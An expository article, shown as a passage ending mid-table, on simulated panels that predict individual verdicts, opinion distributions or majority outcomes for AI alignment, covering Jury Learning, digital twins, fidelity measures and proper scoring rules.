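# Individual verdicts, opinion distributions or majority outcomes as targets for simulated panels

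## What a simulated panel can be asked to predict

A simulated panel is an AI model, or a set of models, that predicts how a group of people would judge cases the group has never seen. AI developers use simulated panels when they want human judgment on questions with no agreed answer, such as whether a chatbot should take sides in a policy argument, but need far more judgments than people can give. Before building a panel, they have to decide whether it should predict what each member would say, how the members would divide, or which side would win.

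### Why developers ask a panel, and why they simulate one

A chatbot's developer has to choose its default behavior. This is easy when a user asks for a sum or a historical date, but harder when the question is about a disputed policy, because sensible people want different things from the answer. OpenAI consulted outsiders because, according to its *Collective alignment* (2025), no single person or institution should define ideal behavior for everyone, and defaults matter a great deal even where users can customize. It recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, each of whom ranked four candidate replies to between 5 and 20 prompts. The researchers chose prompts for which the best reply was plausibly a matter of opinion. They compared the rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, and adopted some changes to it.

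A thousand people are enough for a survey but very few for training a model. Three terms are needed to explain why. The *policy* is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, so the same prompt can produce different responses. The *reward* is a number assigned to each response, and training makes high-reward responses more likely. A *reward model* is a second model that assigns the reward by predicting human judgments of responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally let the policy generate responses, score each one with the reward model and adjust the policy. People judge responses only in the second step. In the third, the reward model's predictions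 replace human judgments, and Lambert calls its signal at best a proxy for the real objective.

At the final step, human judges can no longer supply enough verdicts. A small run in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), on one machine with eight graphics processors, scored 1,024 responses in each of 60 iterations, for a total of 61,440 responses in 3.3 hours, or about five a second. Twelve people judging every response would together have to give about 62 verdicts a second. They couldn't judge the responses in advance, because the policy writes them during the run and its responses change as it learns. Larger runs would require even more verdicts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one that generated 8,192 answers in every round of sampling.

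A model trained on a small amount of human feedback can supply the rest. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this method to train programs to play Atari games and move simulated robots, with human feedback on less than 1% of the programs' interactions. For language models, *RLHF Workflow* (2024) describes a representative group of human labelers as the ideal source of preferences, but one too expensive for open-source developers, so it uses a learned preference model instead. An ordinary reward model gives each response one score, as though one person were judging. A simulated panel saves the same expense without settling in advance whose judgment the score represents.

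Simulated panels also have uses outside training. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had AI agents each interview a person and then speak for that person in a discussion among agents about how to divide an AI safety budget. Most of the 746 participants preferred to take part directly. Still, compared with a baseline in which a single AI system wrote the policy, the agents closed 68% of the gap to direct participation in reported satisfaction and 82% in fairness. Anthis and colleagues recommend using the method to amplify human input, but advise against using it to replace people.

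### Three targets for one case

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, would help the US economy. The assistant lays out the evidence on both sides and concludes that it probably would. The question comes from *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of criteria for good replies written by members of the public. One participant wanted both sides laid out so that users could reach their own conclusion, while another wanted the assistant to weigh both sides and reach a conclusion itself. The reply and the panel that follows are invented. Twelve people answer yes or no to "Is this an acceptable reply?", and seven say yes.

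Let $i$ number the cases and $j$ the members, from 1 to $n$, with $n = 12$ here. Member $j$'s verdict on case $i$ is $v_{ij}$, which equals 1 for yes and 0 for no. The share $s_i$ is the fraction who say yes, and the majority outcome $m_i$ is the verdict of more than half the panel:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} v_{ij}, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_i > 1/2 \\ 0 & \text{if } s_i < 1/2 \end{cases}$$

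A 6 to 6 tie has no majority, so it needs a rule for how to count it. For example, *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) counts an online comment as toxic if at least half the raters call it toxic. A hat marks a prediction, so $\hat{s}_i$ is the predicted share.

The twelve verdicts determine the share, which determines the majority. Neither step can generally be reversed, because each discards information about which of the $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ possible combinations of verdicts the twelve people gave.

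| Target | Value in the running case | Patterns of verdicts with that value |
|---|---|---|
| Individual verdicts, $v_{i1}, \dots, v_{i12}$ | seven 1s and five 0s, each tied to a person | 1 |
| Share, $s_i$ | 7/12, about 0.58 | 792 |
| Majority outcome, $m_i$ | 1 (yes) | 1,586 |

In a second case, a manager asks how to avoid hiring women without being sued, and the assistant declines to help. Eleven of the twelve approve. The majority outcome is 1 in both cases, so a predictor trained only on majority outcomes receives the same label for each. Yet it would take only two changes of mind to reverse the first result and six to reverse the second.

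The share separates those two cases, but it doesn't show which members approved. Suppose the assistant answers the basic income question again, this time listing the evidence without drawing any conclusion, and seven people approve of this reply as well. The share is 7/12 both times whether the same seven people approved of both replies or members 1 to 7 approved of the first and members 6 to 12 of the second, in which case only two people like both. The difference becomes serious over a hundred cases, because a record of shares doesn't show whether the same five people lose every time or different people lose in different cases.

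Hitzig and colleagues found that real raters' collective preferences were easier to predict than their individual ones. They turned their crowd-written criteria into a single score for each response, then asked 982 participants to rank new responses. A given rater preferred the higher-scored response of a pair a little over 60% of the time, while the scores matched the crowd's aggregate ranking on about 75% of pairs. Part of that difference is arithmetic. If seven of twelve people prefer response A to response B, a single score for everybody can match at most seven of them, or 58%, even when it matches the majority. To match more than seven, a predictor has to distinguish between people.

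*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition with separate tasks for predicting a particular annotator's label and the distribution of labels. Some teams predicted the individual labels and added them up to get the distribution, as in the arithmetic above. This sum is exact for real verdicts, but adding up predicted verdicts can distort the distribution. If each of twelve members has a 58% chance of saying yes and the predictor fills in the likelier verdict for each, it predicts a unanimous panel. Averaging the twelve probabilities instead gives an expected yes share of 58%.

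### Graded scales

When verdicts are yes or no, the average determines the whole distribution. The average of the 1s and 0s is the share $s_i$ who said yes, and the share who said no is $1 - s_i$. This no longer holds when members have more than two answers to choose from.

Suppose the twelve panel members rate a reply from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (ideal). If all of them give it a 3, the average is 3. If six give it a 1 and six give it a 5, the average is still 3, even though half the panel finds the reply unacceptable. A prediction of the average alone would not distinguish these cases. Predicting the full distribution takes four numbers, since the fractions of the panel giving each of the five ratings must add up to 1.

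The average of a real panel's ratings can also express an opinion that no panelist holds. In an example from Leonardelli and colleagues, four annotators used a scale from −5 to 5 to rate how closely "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" paraphrase each other. Their ratings were −3, −1, 4 and 5, which average to 1.25, a weak yes.

### The panel and the population behind it

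Developers usually want to know about a larger population, such as a country's adults or a product's users, rather than twelve particular people. Write $p_i$ for the share of that population who would say yes to case $i$. The panel's share $s_i$ is then an estimate of $p_i$, and a rough one with only twelve members. For a panel drawn at random, a share of 58% has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. Even if only 45% of the population would say yes, a random panel of twelve would have a yes majority of seven or more about a quarter of the time.

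A thousand random members would bring the standard error below two points, but enlarging a panel doesn't correct a bias in who gets invited. OpenAI's participants had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) reports a similar complaint from researchers who study annotators' differences, that aggregate labels often represent the population's opinions poorly even after diverse recruitment.

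Ten thousand simulated members modeled on the same twelve people provide no more evidence about the public than those twelve did, which is easy to forget when simulated members are so easy to generate. A predictor can therefore be accurate about the panel that sat and wrong about the population, and testing it against the panel's own verdicts measures only its accuracy about the panel.

### A divided panel and an unsure predictor

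Suppose a predictor outputs 0.58 for the running case. This could mean that about seven in twelve people approve, or that the panel is unanimous and the predictor assigns a 58% probability to the unanimous answer being yes. More information about the panel would move the second figure toward 0 or 1 but leave the first unchanged, because the people really are divided. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) proposes recording both the probability of each label (first-order uncertainty) and the uncertainty about those probabilities (second-order uncertainty). For a simulated panel, that means reporting a predicted share with a margin of error.

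A model's confidence in a verdict can differ widely from the share of people who agree with it. Yadav audited a cheap commercial moderation model on 142,658 online comments, using data on the fraction of human raters who called each comment toxic. Where the model gave a 97% probability of toxicity, on average 49% of raters agreed. Its confidence had practically no relation to how divided the raters were (a rank correlation of −0.04). The sample deliberately over-represented contested comments, and not every model fails this way, since specialist toxicity classifiers tracked disagreement much better. But whatever the model, a rater fraction near one half reflects a split over contested values, and Yadav argues that it is a mistake to read it as a 50% chance that an action is objectively wrong.

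Polling several models does not solve the problem, because models trained on similar data often agree where people disagree. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) compared eight image classifiers with human annotators on two datasets. Among the images that divided the annotators, the classifiers disagreed with one another on only 21.6% in one dataset and 53.5% in the other. On the rest, all eight gave the same answer.

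### From consensus labels to distributions

Most of the methods for simulating panels come from research on annotation, the work of labeling text so that models can learn from it. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys more than 110 works on annotation and classifies the methods by what they predict: a consensus label for each item, each annotator's label, a label for each group of annotators, or the full distribution of labels. It also classifies them by *pooling*, which is how much a method uses one annotator's answers to predict another's. The most successful methods pool partially, learning what annotators have in common while allowing for their differences.

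Their annotator target corresponds to the individual verdicts $v_{ij}$, and their distribution target, for yes-or-no questions, corresponds to the share $s_i$. A group prediction can be a share over part of the panel. The consensus target is harder to map to this notation. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method that assumes each item has one hidden true label and estimates it together with every annotator's error rates. Under that assumption, the five people who rejected the basic income reply made a mistake. The majority outcome $m_i$ records only which side had more votes, without assuming that a correct answer exists.

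Later work dropped the assumption that each item has a single correct answer. From about 2018, neural networks used one shared component to read the text and a separate output layer for each annotator. Newer designs represent each annotator by a learned list of numbers, which scales to thousands of people. Jury Learning, a 2022 system, uses predictions from this kind of model to assemble juries with a chosen make-up. Methods that predict whole distributions came last, and Xu and Jurgens still find few of them.

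That order is chronological, not a ranking. The old view of disagreement as noise has some support. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that annotators give inconsistent responses around 25% of the time, so part of any 7 to 5 split may be due to carelessness. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports that majority voting is still the most common practice and that modeling people individually is difficult. In one emotion dataset it describes, the number of items each annotator labeled ranged from 3 to 4,800.

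Annotation researchers call the majority outcome a *hard label* and the distribution a *soft label*. In *Perspectives in Play* (2025), Muscato, Passaro and colleagues trained classifiers on each kind for four subjective tasks, including hate speech and irony, and the soft-label versions came closer to the human distribution on all four. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), which tested soft labels on sexism detection in Arabic, the models matched annotators better on contested comments but worse on unanimous ones, and they marked more comments as contested than the annotators had.

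## Predicting each member's verdict

The most detailed target is a probability for every pairing of a case with a person:

$$q_{ij} = \Pr(v_{ij} = 1 \mid \text{case } i, \text{ person } j)$$

For the reply about basic income, a simulated panel might give member 1 a 90% chance of approving and member 8 a 20% chance. The average of the twelve probabilities is the expected share who approve, so good individual predictions also give a good prediction of the share. The developer sees only a single yes or no from each member, not the probability $q_{ij}$, and so has to check the predicted probabilities against many verdicts. This check should use a strictly proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score to the true probability.

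Some systems learn a representation of each panel member from that member's past verdicts. Others prompt a language model with a description of the member, which can range from a list of traits to the transcript of a long interview.

### Jury Learning

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) models individual people from their past verdicts on whether social media comments are toxic. It uses an existing dataset of 107,620 comments, each rated by five people on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Each of the 17,280 raters had rated at least 20 comments and stated their gender, race, politics and a few other traits. When the researchers reduced the ratings to toxic or not toxic, raters disagreed with each other 35.9% of the time.

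The model uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network learns in training and that place similar things close together. A content embedding, produced by a language model trained on tweets, represents the text of the comment and makes it possible to predict ratings for comments that nobody has rated. Group embeddings represent the rater's stated traits and pool the evidence from everyone who shares them. An annotator embedding represents how the individual differs from those groups. Another network combines all of these, including interactions such as one between a subject and a rater, and outputs the expected rating from that person. With yes-or-no verdicts, the expected verdict is $q_{ij}$. The design comes from recommender systems that predict what a viewer will think of a film, but those systems can usually draw on other viewers' ratings of the same film, while this model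 has no earlier ratings of the comment.

Gordon and colleagues tested the model on 5,000 comments it had not seen in training. A standard classifier, which makes one prediction per comment for everyone, was off by 0.90 points on average when predicting individual ratings. A version of the jury model that used raters' group traits but not their identities was off by 0.81, and the full model by 0.61. About two thirds of the improvement came from information about individual raters.

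Some of that information may be simply how strict each rater is. Earlier work on the same dataset, cited by Gordon and colleagues, made individual predictions far more accurate by adding or subtracting a fixed amount for each rater. A model that has learned only that member 4 is strict will predict a no from member 4 on every borderline case, whatever the subject. The error figures do not show whether a model has learned only this or also what member 4 objects to.

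To classify a comment, a moderator first specifies a jury, such as six women and six men. The system randomly selects raters who fit the twelve seats, predicts each one's rating and averages the ratings. It repeats this process many times, 100 in the evaluation, and returns the median of the averages. An unlucky draw or a few badly modeled people have little effect on this *median-of-means* verdict, but an error common to most jurors can still distort it. The repeated draws also show how much the verdict depends on which raters are selected. For example, 85 of the 100 juries might find the comment toxic.

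The system can also look for a *counterfactual jury*, the smallest change in make-up that would reverse a verdict. Let $a_k$ be the number of seats that group $k$ holds, $a_k^*$ the number it would hold on the changed jury, and $r_k$ its predicted rating. An average above 1 counts as toxic, so to reverse a non-toxic verdict the system solves

$$\min_{a^*} \sum_k (a_k - a_k^*)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k a_k^* = 12 \ \text{ and } \ \frac{1}{12}\sum_k a_k^* r_k > 1$$

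with a whole number of seats for each group. Suppose group A has a predicted rating of 1.5 and group B one of 0.7. A jury of four As and eight Bs averages 0.97 and lets the comment stand. Moving a single seat from B to A raises the average to 1.03 and reverses the verdict.

The jury's collective rating was easier to predict than its members' ratings, because averaging cancels errors that point in different directions. For 550 comments with ten raters each, the jury model's average error on the mean of the ten ratings was 0.27, against 0.41 for the standard classifier. If the jurors' errors had been independent, averaging ten of them would have cut the individual error of 0.61 to roughly 0.19, so some of the error was common to the jurors. The jury model did better than the standard classifier partly because it took account of which ten people had rated each comment. With only ten raters,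 the mean depends heavily on who they are. On a very large random panel, individual quirks would mostly average out, and knowing the members' identities would help much less.

The researchers also asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries, and could analyze 16 of them. The moderators gave non-white jurors 2.9 times the representation they had in the dataset. Their juries reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions, mostly on divisive material. Raters disagreed 46.4% of the time about the comments whose decisions were reversed and 37.2% of the time about the rest. Both the makeup of the jury and the model making the predictions changed, so the 13.6% overstates the effect of composition if the two models often give different results.

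### What only individual predictions permit

Suppose that six of the twelve panel members use AI assistants every day and six hardly ever do, and that all six daily users and one other member approved the basic income reply. The developer then learns that only a quarter of the public uses assistants daily. Reweighting the panel to match lowers approval from 58% to about 38%, so the majority is now against the reply. A predictor trained on the panel's shares could not make this correction, because its training data didn't show who approved. Separate predictions for the two groups would allow the correction, but only if the developer had thought of that division before training. With individual predictions, the developer can divide the panel later by any recorded characteristic. Gordon and colleagues also let the panel's make-up depend on the case, for instance by reserving half the seats for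 women when a comment concerns sexual harassment.

Individual predictions also let an organization change its aggregation rule after training. Some new rules, such as raising the threshold from half to two thirds, require only the share of members who approve. Others depend on how each member voted. A rule that requires a majority in each group, daily and occasional users, would reject the basic income reply because only one of the six occasional users approved. A rule that gives extra weight to people who have lost many earlier votes requires a record of each person across cases.

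The third advantage is that individual predictions show who dissents. Gordon and colleagues argue that a developer choosing a classifier needs to know who disagrees and why, which a count of dissenters does not show. But predictions are least reliable for these people. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 prediction algorithms on 46 datasets of rated English text and found larger errors for raters whose ratings more often differed from other people's ratings of the same text. Part of this is expected, since any predictor that leans toward the average will have larger errors for people far from it. Having more ratings from a person did not significantly improve predictions for that person.

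Predicting each member's verdict also creates a privacy risk, because a record detailed enough to do so may let an outsider infer that member's views or traits. Gordon and colleagues do not solve this problem.

### Three levels of fidelity

A developer can describe a person in a prompt and ask a language model to answer as that person would, without first collecting hundreds of thousands of verdicts. Researchers call a simulation of a specific person a *digital twin*. A digital twin's answers can look convincing for reasons unrelated to the person.

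Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, separate these reasons by splitting every answer into the average human answer to the question, which they call the item mean, and the person's departure from it. For yes-or-no verdicts the item mean is the share, so

$$v_{ij} = s_i + d_{ij}$$

In the basic income case, the share of members who approve the reply is 7/12. An approving member's verdict differs from that share by +5/12, and a rejecting member's by −7/12.

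Ahn and colleagues then define three levels of fidelity. *Item-mean fidelity* requires the average prediction for each question to match the average human answer. *Distributional fidelity* also requires the predictions to spread around that average as the human answers do. *Individual fidelity* requires each person's predicted departure from the average to match their actual departure.

A simulated panel could reproduce the split on every case with no information about who holds which view, and comparing averages or distributions would not reveal this. Suppose a simulated panel correctly predicts which seven of twelve members approve and which five do not. If the twelve predictions are then reassigned to members at random, there are still seven yeses and five noes, so the average and the spread are unchanged, but on average only about six predictions match the right person.

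To measure individual fidelity, Ahn and colleagues subtract the human average for each question from both the human answers and the predictions, and square the correlation between what remains:

$$R^2_{\text{dep}} = \mathrm{Corr}^2\left(v_{ij} - s_i,\ \hat{v}_{ij} - s_i\right)$$

The result is the percentage of the variance in people's departures that the predictions explain. For example, if 60% of one half of a population approves of something and 40% of the other half does, knowing which half a person belongs to explains 4% of the variance in verdicts.

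Few researchers test whether a model predicts each person's answers better than the average answer to each question does. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers favorable to using language models in place of people. Six of them compared predictions with each participant's answers across several questions, and none of the six ran this test.

### How much of the person a digital twin captures

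Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran the largest trial of digital twins, reported in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which about 2,000 Americans each answered more than 500 questions on demographics, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They invited these people to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or attitudes toward hiring algorithms. GPT-4.1 then answered the same questions as each person after reading that person's earlier answers.

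On a scale where 1 is perfect, the twins' accuracy was 0.748. It was 0.746 with only 14 demographic facts about each person, 0.734 with no personal information, and 0.629 with random answers, so the hundreds of survey answers per person added almost nothing to accuracy. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues also measured the correlation between the twins' answers and the humans' across participants. It averaged 0.197, compared with 0.145 for twins with demographics alone. On 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins differed from one another less than the people did.

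The full record improved the correlation without improving accuracy, and Peng and colleagues give an example of how this happens. Two people with similar demographics rate themselves 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. Twins that both answer 3 are each off by one point, as are twins that answer 3 and 5, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order. That order would still be useful for a simulated panel, because it would indicate who is more likely to object even where the predicted ratings are off.

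Ahn and colleagues reanalyzed these results and three other datasets: a retest of the Twin-2K-500 participants, a survey from the 2016 US election, and a collection of social science experiments. They compared the language models with a baseline that uses no information about the person and predicts their answer to each question from the other participants' average answer.

| Data and language model | Model's accuracy | Baseline's accuracy | Variance in departures the model explains |
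|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-study, GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| 2016 election survey, GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| Social science experiments, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The accuracy scales differ between rows, but the baseline is more accurate than the models in every row. A developer with a new case has no human average to use, so the baseline isn't a practical alternative to simulation. Its success does show how little of the models' accuracy depended on knowing the person. The models still captured some individual differences. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned each mega-study participant's predictions to another participant in the same study, the explained variance dropped from 4.4% to almost zero. These models are now old, but somewhat newer ones, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better on the mega-study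 data.

How consistently people answer limits how well any predictor can do. Twin-2K-500 participants answered some questions twice, typically about four weeks apart, and 61.2% of the variance in their departures from the average was stable between the two occasions. This is the *retest ceiling*, the most that any predictor could explain if the remainder is random. GPT-4.1-mini explained 5.3%, only about 9% of that ceiling.

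A general tendency to answer high or low, like a panel member's overall strictness, accounted for only 6.4 percentage points of the stable part, and the model recovered about a third of that. The other 54.8 points were specific to particular questions, as when a panel member approves of most replies but objects whenever an assistant takes sides. The model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%.

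The model did much better on policy questions. It recovered 13.4 points of question-specific variance on ten questions about participants' own support for policies, against 0.4 points on 29 questions outside the policy task, although people's answers contained about as much stable signal in both sets. This is encouraging for panels that judge contested political replies. Ahn and colleagues explain the difference by suggesting that a personal record helps only with questions related to what it contains. A political subject does not guarantee better predictions, however, since Peng and colleagues found below-average correlations on political outcomes.

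Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on human answers, made the twins more varied but no more like the people they represented. Peng and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier survey answers. In Ahn and colleagues' reanalysis, the typical spread of its predictions rose from 63% of the human spread to 93%, while the question-specific variance it recovered fell from 4.31 percentage points to 1.71. The tuned twins differed from one another almost as much as real people do, but those differences corresponded less closely to the differences between the actual participants. Checking only the spread would therefore have made the fine-tuning look successful.

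### Why interview-based agents score well

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports results that look far more favorable. An AI interviewer talked with each of 1,052 US adults for about two hours. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 then simulated each person's answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes. The participants also answered the questions themselves twice, two weeks apart, and their second answers matched their first 79.5% of the time. Researchers often divide a simulation's accuracy by this retest figure to get *normalized accuracy*.

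| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy | Share of retest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |

A predictor can have high normalized accuracy while predicting individuals poorly, because agreeing with the majority earns most of the score. Suppose three quarters of a panel's members side with the majority on every case, and members repeat their own verdicts 85% of the time. A predictor that gives everyone the majority verdict is right 75% of the time, which is 88% of retest accuracy, but it identifies no dissenters. Something similar happened with Twin-2K-500, whose twins reached about 87.7% of retest accuracy in their original evaluation, according to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026). In Ahn and colleagues'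 reconstruction, the twins scored 89.0% and the item-mean baseline scored 92.6%.

That explanation is incomplete, because Park and colleagues' agents do capture individuals. The best prompted version beat the most common answer by 13.5 percentage points, closing two thirds of the gap between that baseline and the participants' own consistency. This is probably because the information suited the questions. People who have talked for two hours about their lives, families and views on social issues have revealed a lot about how they would answer an attitude survey, even after the researchers removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview. The same material did not help predict behavior in economic games with real money, where the average error was 0.29 for predictions from interviews and surveys and 0.27 for predictions from demographics.

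Fine-tuning also helped in Park and colleagues' study, raising an open model's accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%, but that model was trained on other participants' answers to the test questions. The fine-tuned model in the mega-study was not trained on anyone's answers to the test questions. A simulated panel judging new cases has no such answers to train on either, so the mega-study's result is the more relevant warning.

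### Moral verdicts and other recent tests

The published test closest to a panel's actual work uses a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, predicted how particular commenters would judge new conflicts, using about 212,000 verdicts from 13,000 people. A classifier was right 67.0% of the time with no personal text, and 71.4% of the time when given the commenter's five past comments that most resembled the new conflict.

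About 70% of the verdicts cleared the person who asked, so always predicting that verdict would have been nearly as accurate as the classifier. The benefit of the personal comments is clearer in macro F1, which weights both verdicts equally. They raised that score from 56.0 to 62.6, while always predicting the more common verdict would score about 41. The comments helped the classifier identify some of the harsher judges. Using five relevant comments worked better than using everything a person had written.

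*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports another favorable result, from Germany. It tested twins of 500 members of a long-running household survey on 183 withheld questions. With demographics alone, correlations across people ranged from about 0.25 to 0.36, depending on the model and prompt. With the full survey history, the best reached 0.59. But most of the withheld questions concerned topics such as jobs, housing, income and migration, and only about seven dealt with attitudes, values or personality. A person's other circumstances may largely determine whether she owns her home, but they don't determine her opinion on whether a chatbot should take sides.

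Other studies found weaker results. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used the survey histories of 500 Dutch panelists to predict their later answers. Exact matches rose only from 47.8% with no personal information to about 53%, while the distance between the simulated and real answer distributions fell by more than 40%. The personas did worst on people with rare answer patterns, as Lowmanstone and colleagues' algorithms did on dissenters. Ahn and colleagues reported a median correlation across people of just 0.028 in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*

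In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 and three open models the posts of particular Facebook users and asked the models to fill in a personality questionnaire as those users. Including the posts did not consistently make the answers more accurate, and predictions were unreliable for people with very high or very low scores. Stronger current models might make better predictions from the same posts.

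### From a group's views to a person's

A common objection to simulated panels is that group traits don't determine what a person thinks. Inferring an individual's view from a group's average is called the *ecological fallacy*. The objection holds in the population described earlier, where 60% of one half approves and 40% of the other. A 20-point gap is large for a poll, but anyone who predicted each person's verdict from the majority in that person's half would be wrong 40% of the time.

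Studies of rater demographics seem to disagree because groups can differ in their average ratings even when demographics predict individual ratings very poorly. Henderson and colleagues recount work from 2023 that found systematic differences in ratings by age, gender, race and education. In the same year, an analysis of eight datasets found that such traits explain only a limited part of the variation between raters, and another study got no significant improvement from adding them to models of individuals. In Park and colleagues' study, predictions based on demographics beat always guessing the most common answer by only about one percentage point. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) notes that even when traits do help, the gain often comes from learning the habits of particular annotators, perhaps because an unusual combination of traits identifies one person.

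A language model given a detailed personal record may still rely on the demographics in it. Peng and colleagues gave each digital twin hundreds of answers from the person it represented. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' responses differed by 0.252 from those of the people they represented, but by only 0.132 from those of twins given demographics alone.

Jury Learning partly answers the objection by using group traits mainly to choose jurors. Its predictions combine those traits with what it has learned about the individual, and its interface shows where each juror falls within the group. Gordon and colleagues concede that a single verdict can still hide disagreement inside a group. But choosing jurors by group doesn't depend on the trait being a good predictor. An organization may want women on a jury about harassment because the decision affects them, even if gender is a poor predictor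 of how any one woman will vote. The objection is decisive against using a prediction made from a woman's gender, age and party as her verdict.

The remedy is to collect verdicts from each member, and the choice of cases seems to matter more than their number. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which a model given a few of a person's labels on highly controversial texts clearly outperformed one that treated everyone alike. Together with the Reddit result, this suggests asking panel members about divisive cases similar to those in the simulation, because cases on which everyone agrees show almost nothing about how members differ.

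## Predicting the spread of views

A developer may want to know how divided people are over a case without needing to know how any one of them would judge it. The target is the fraction of a named population that would give each verdict. For yes-or-no verdicts, this is the share $p_i$, and for a scale with $K$ ratings, it is a list of $K$ fractions. The developer has to name the population because American adults and daily users of AI assistants, for example, may divide differently over the same reply. The model takes the case, often with a description of the population, and outputs the fractions without simulating individuals.

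### Scores that reward the true share

Training needs a score that is best when the predicted share equals the true one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the true distribution of the observations. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

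Suppose 60% of a population approves of a reply, and the score compares the predicted share $q$ with the verdict of one person drawn at random. The expected squared error is

$$0.6(1-q)^2 + 0.4q^2 = (q-0.6)^2 + 0.24$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.6$. Cross-entropy charges the model $-\ln q$ when the person says yes and $-\ln(1-q)$ when the person says no, and its expected value is also lowest at 0.6. Accuracy only checks whether the prediction is on the same side of one half as the verdict.

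| Predicted share | Expected squared error | Expected cross-entropy | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.248 | 0.689 | 60% |
| 0.60 | 0.240 | 0.673 | 60% |
| 0.90 | 0.330 | 0.984 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.392 | 1.848 | 60% |

Accuracy is therefore proper but not strictly proper. Reporting 0.6 achieves the best possible accuracy, but so does reporting 0.99, so a developer who picks models by accuracy can't tell the two apart.

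Rewarding a model for matching individual answers can teach it to always give the majority answer. Suppose 60% of people say yes, and the model says yes with probability $q$ and earns 1 whenever its answer matches the person's. Its expected reward is $0.4 + 0.2q$, which is highest when it always says yes. *SanSi* (2026) describes this problem and proposes subtracting from each reward the probability that the model gave to its own answer. A model that says yes 90% of the time then earns an average of 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 for a yes and 0.4 − 0.1 = +0.3 for a no. Training moves probability from yes to no until both averages reach zero, at 60%. On average, this has the same effect as minimizing squared error.

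The same prediction optimizes every strictly proper score, but the scores penalize errors differently, which matters because training always stops short of that prediction. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B with five such scores on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events and tested it on 965 others. Training with squared error and training with the logarithmic score, which is cross-entropy with the sign reversed, produced almost the same squared error on the test questions (0.165 for both, against 0.186 before training). The logarithmic score gave better calibration, meaning that events forecast at 30% happened closer to 30% of the time. Calibration was worst with a score that concentrates its penalties near 50%, even though such a score might seem suited to contested cases. The main comparison used one training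 run per score, so the small differences may be due to chance.

### Distances on a graded scale

With more than two possible verdicts, developers also have to decide which errors count as large. Write $p_k$ for the true fraction giving rating $k$, $q_k$ for the predicted fraction, and $F(k)$ for the fraction giving rating $k$ or lower. Three common measures are

$$\text{cross-entropy} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln q_k$$

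$$\text{total variation} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |p_k - q_k|$$

$$\text{Wasserstein} = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} |F_p(k) - F_q(k)|$$

Total variation is the fraction of answers that would have to change to make the prediction correct. Wasserstein distance also counts how many steps along the scale each of those answers would have to move.

Suppose people rate the basic income reply from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (ideal). Sixty percent give it a 4, and each of the other ratings gets 10%.

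| Distribution over ratings 1 to 5 | Cross-entropy | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| True: 10, 10, 10, 60, 10 | 1.23 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction A: 10, 10, 10, 30, 40 | 1.50 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Prediction B: 40, 10, 10, 30, 10 | 1.50 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Prediction C: 0, 10, 10, 70, 10 | infinite | 0.1 | 0.3 |

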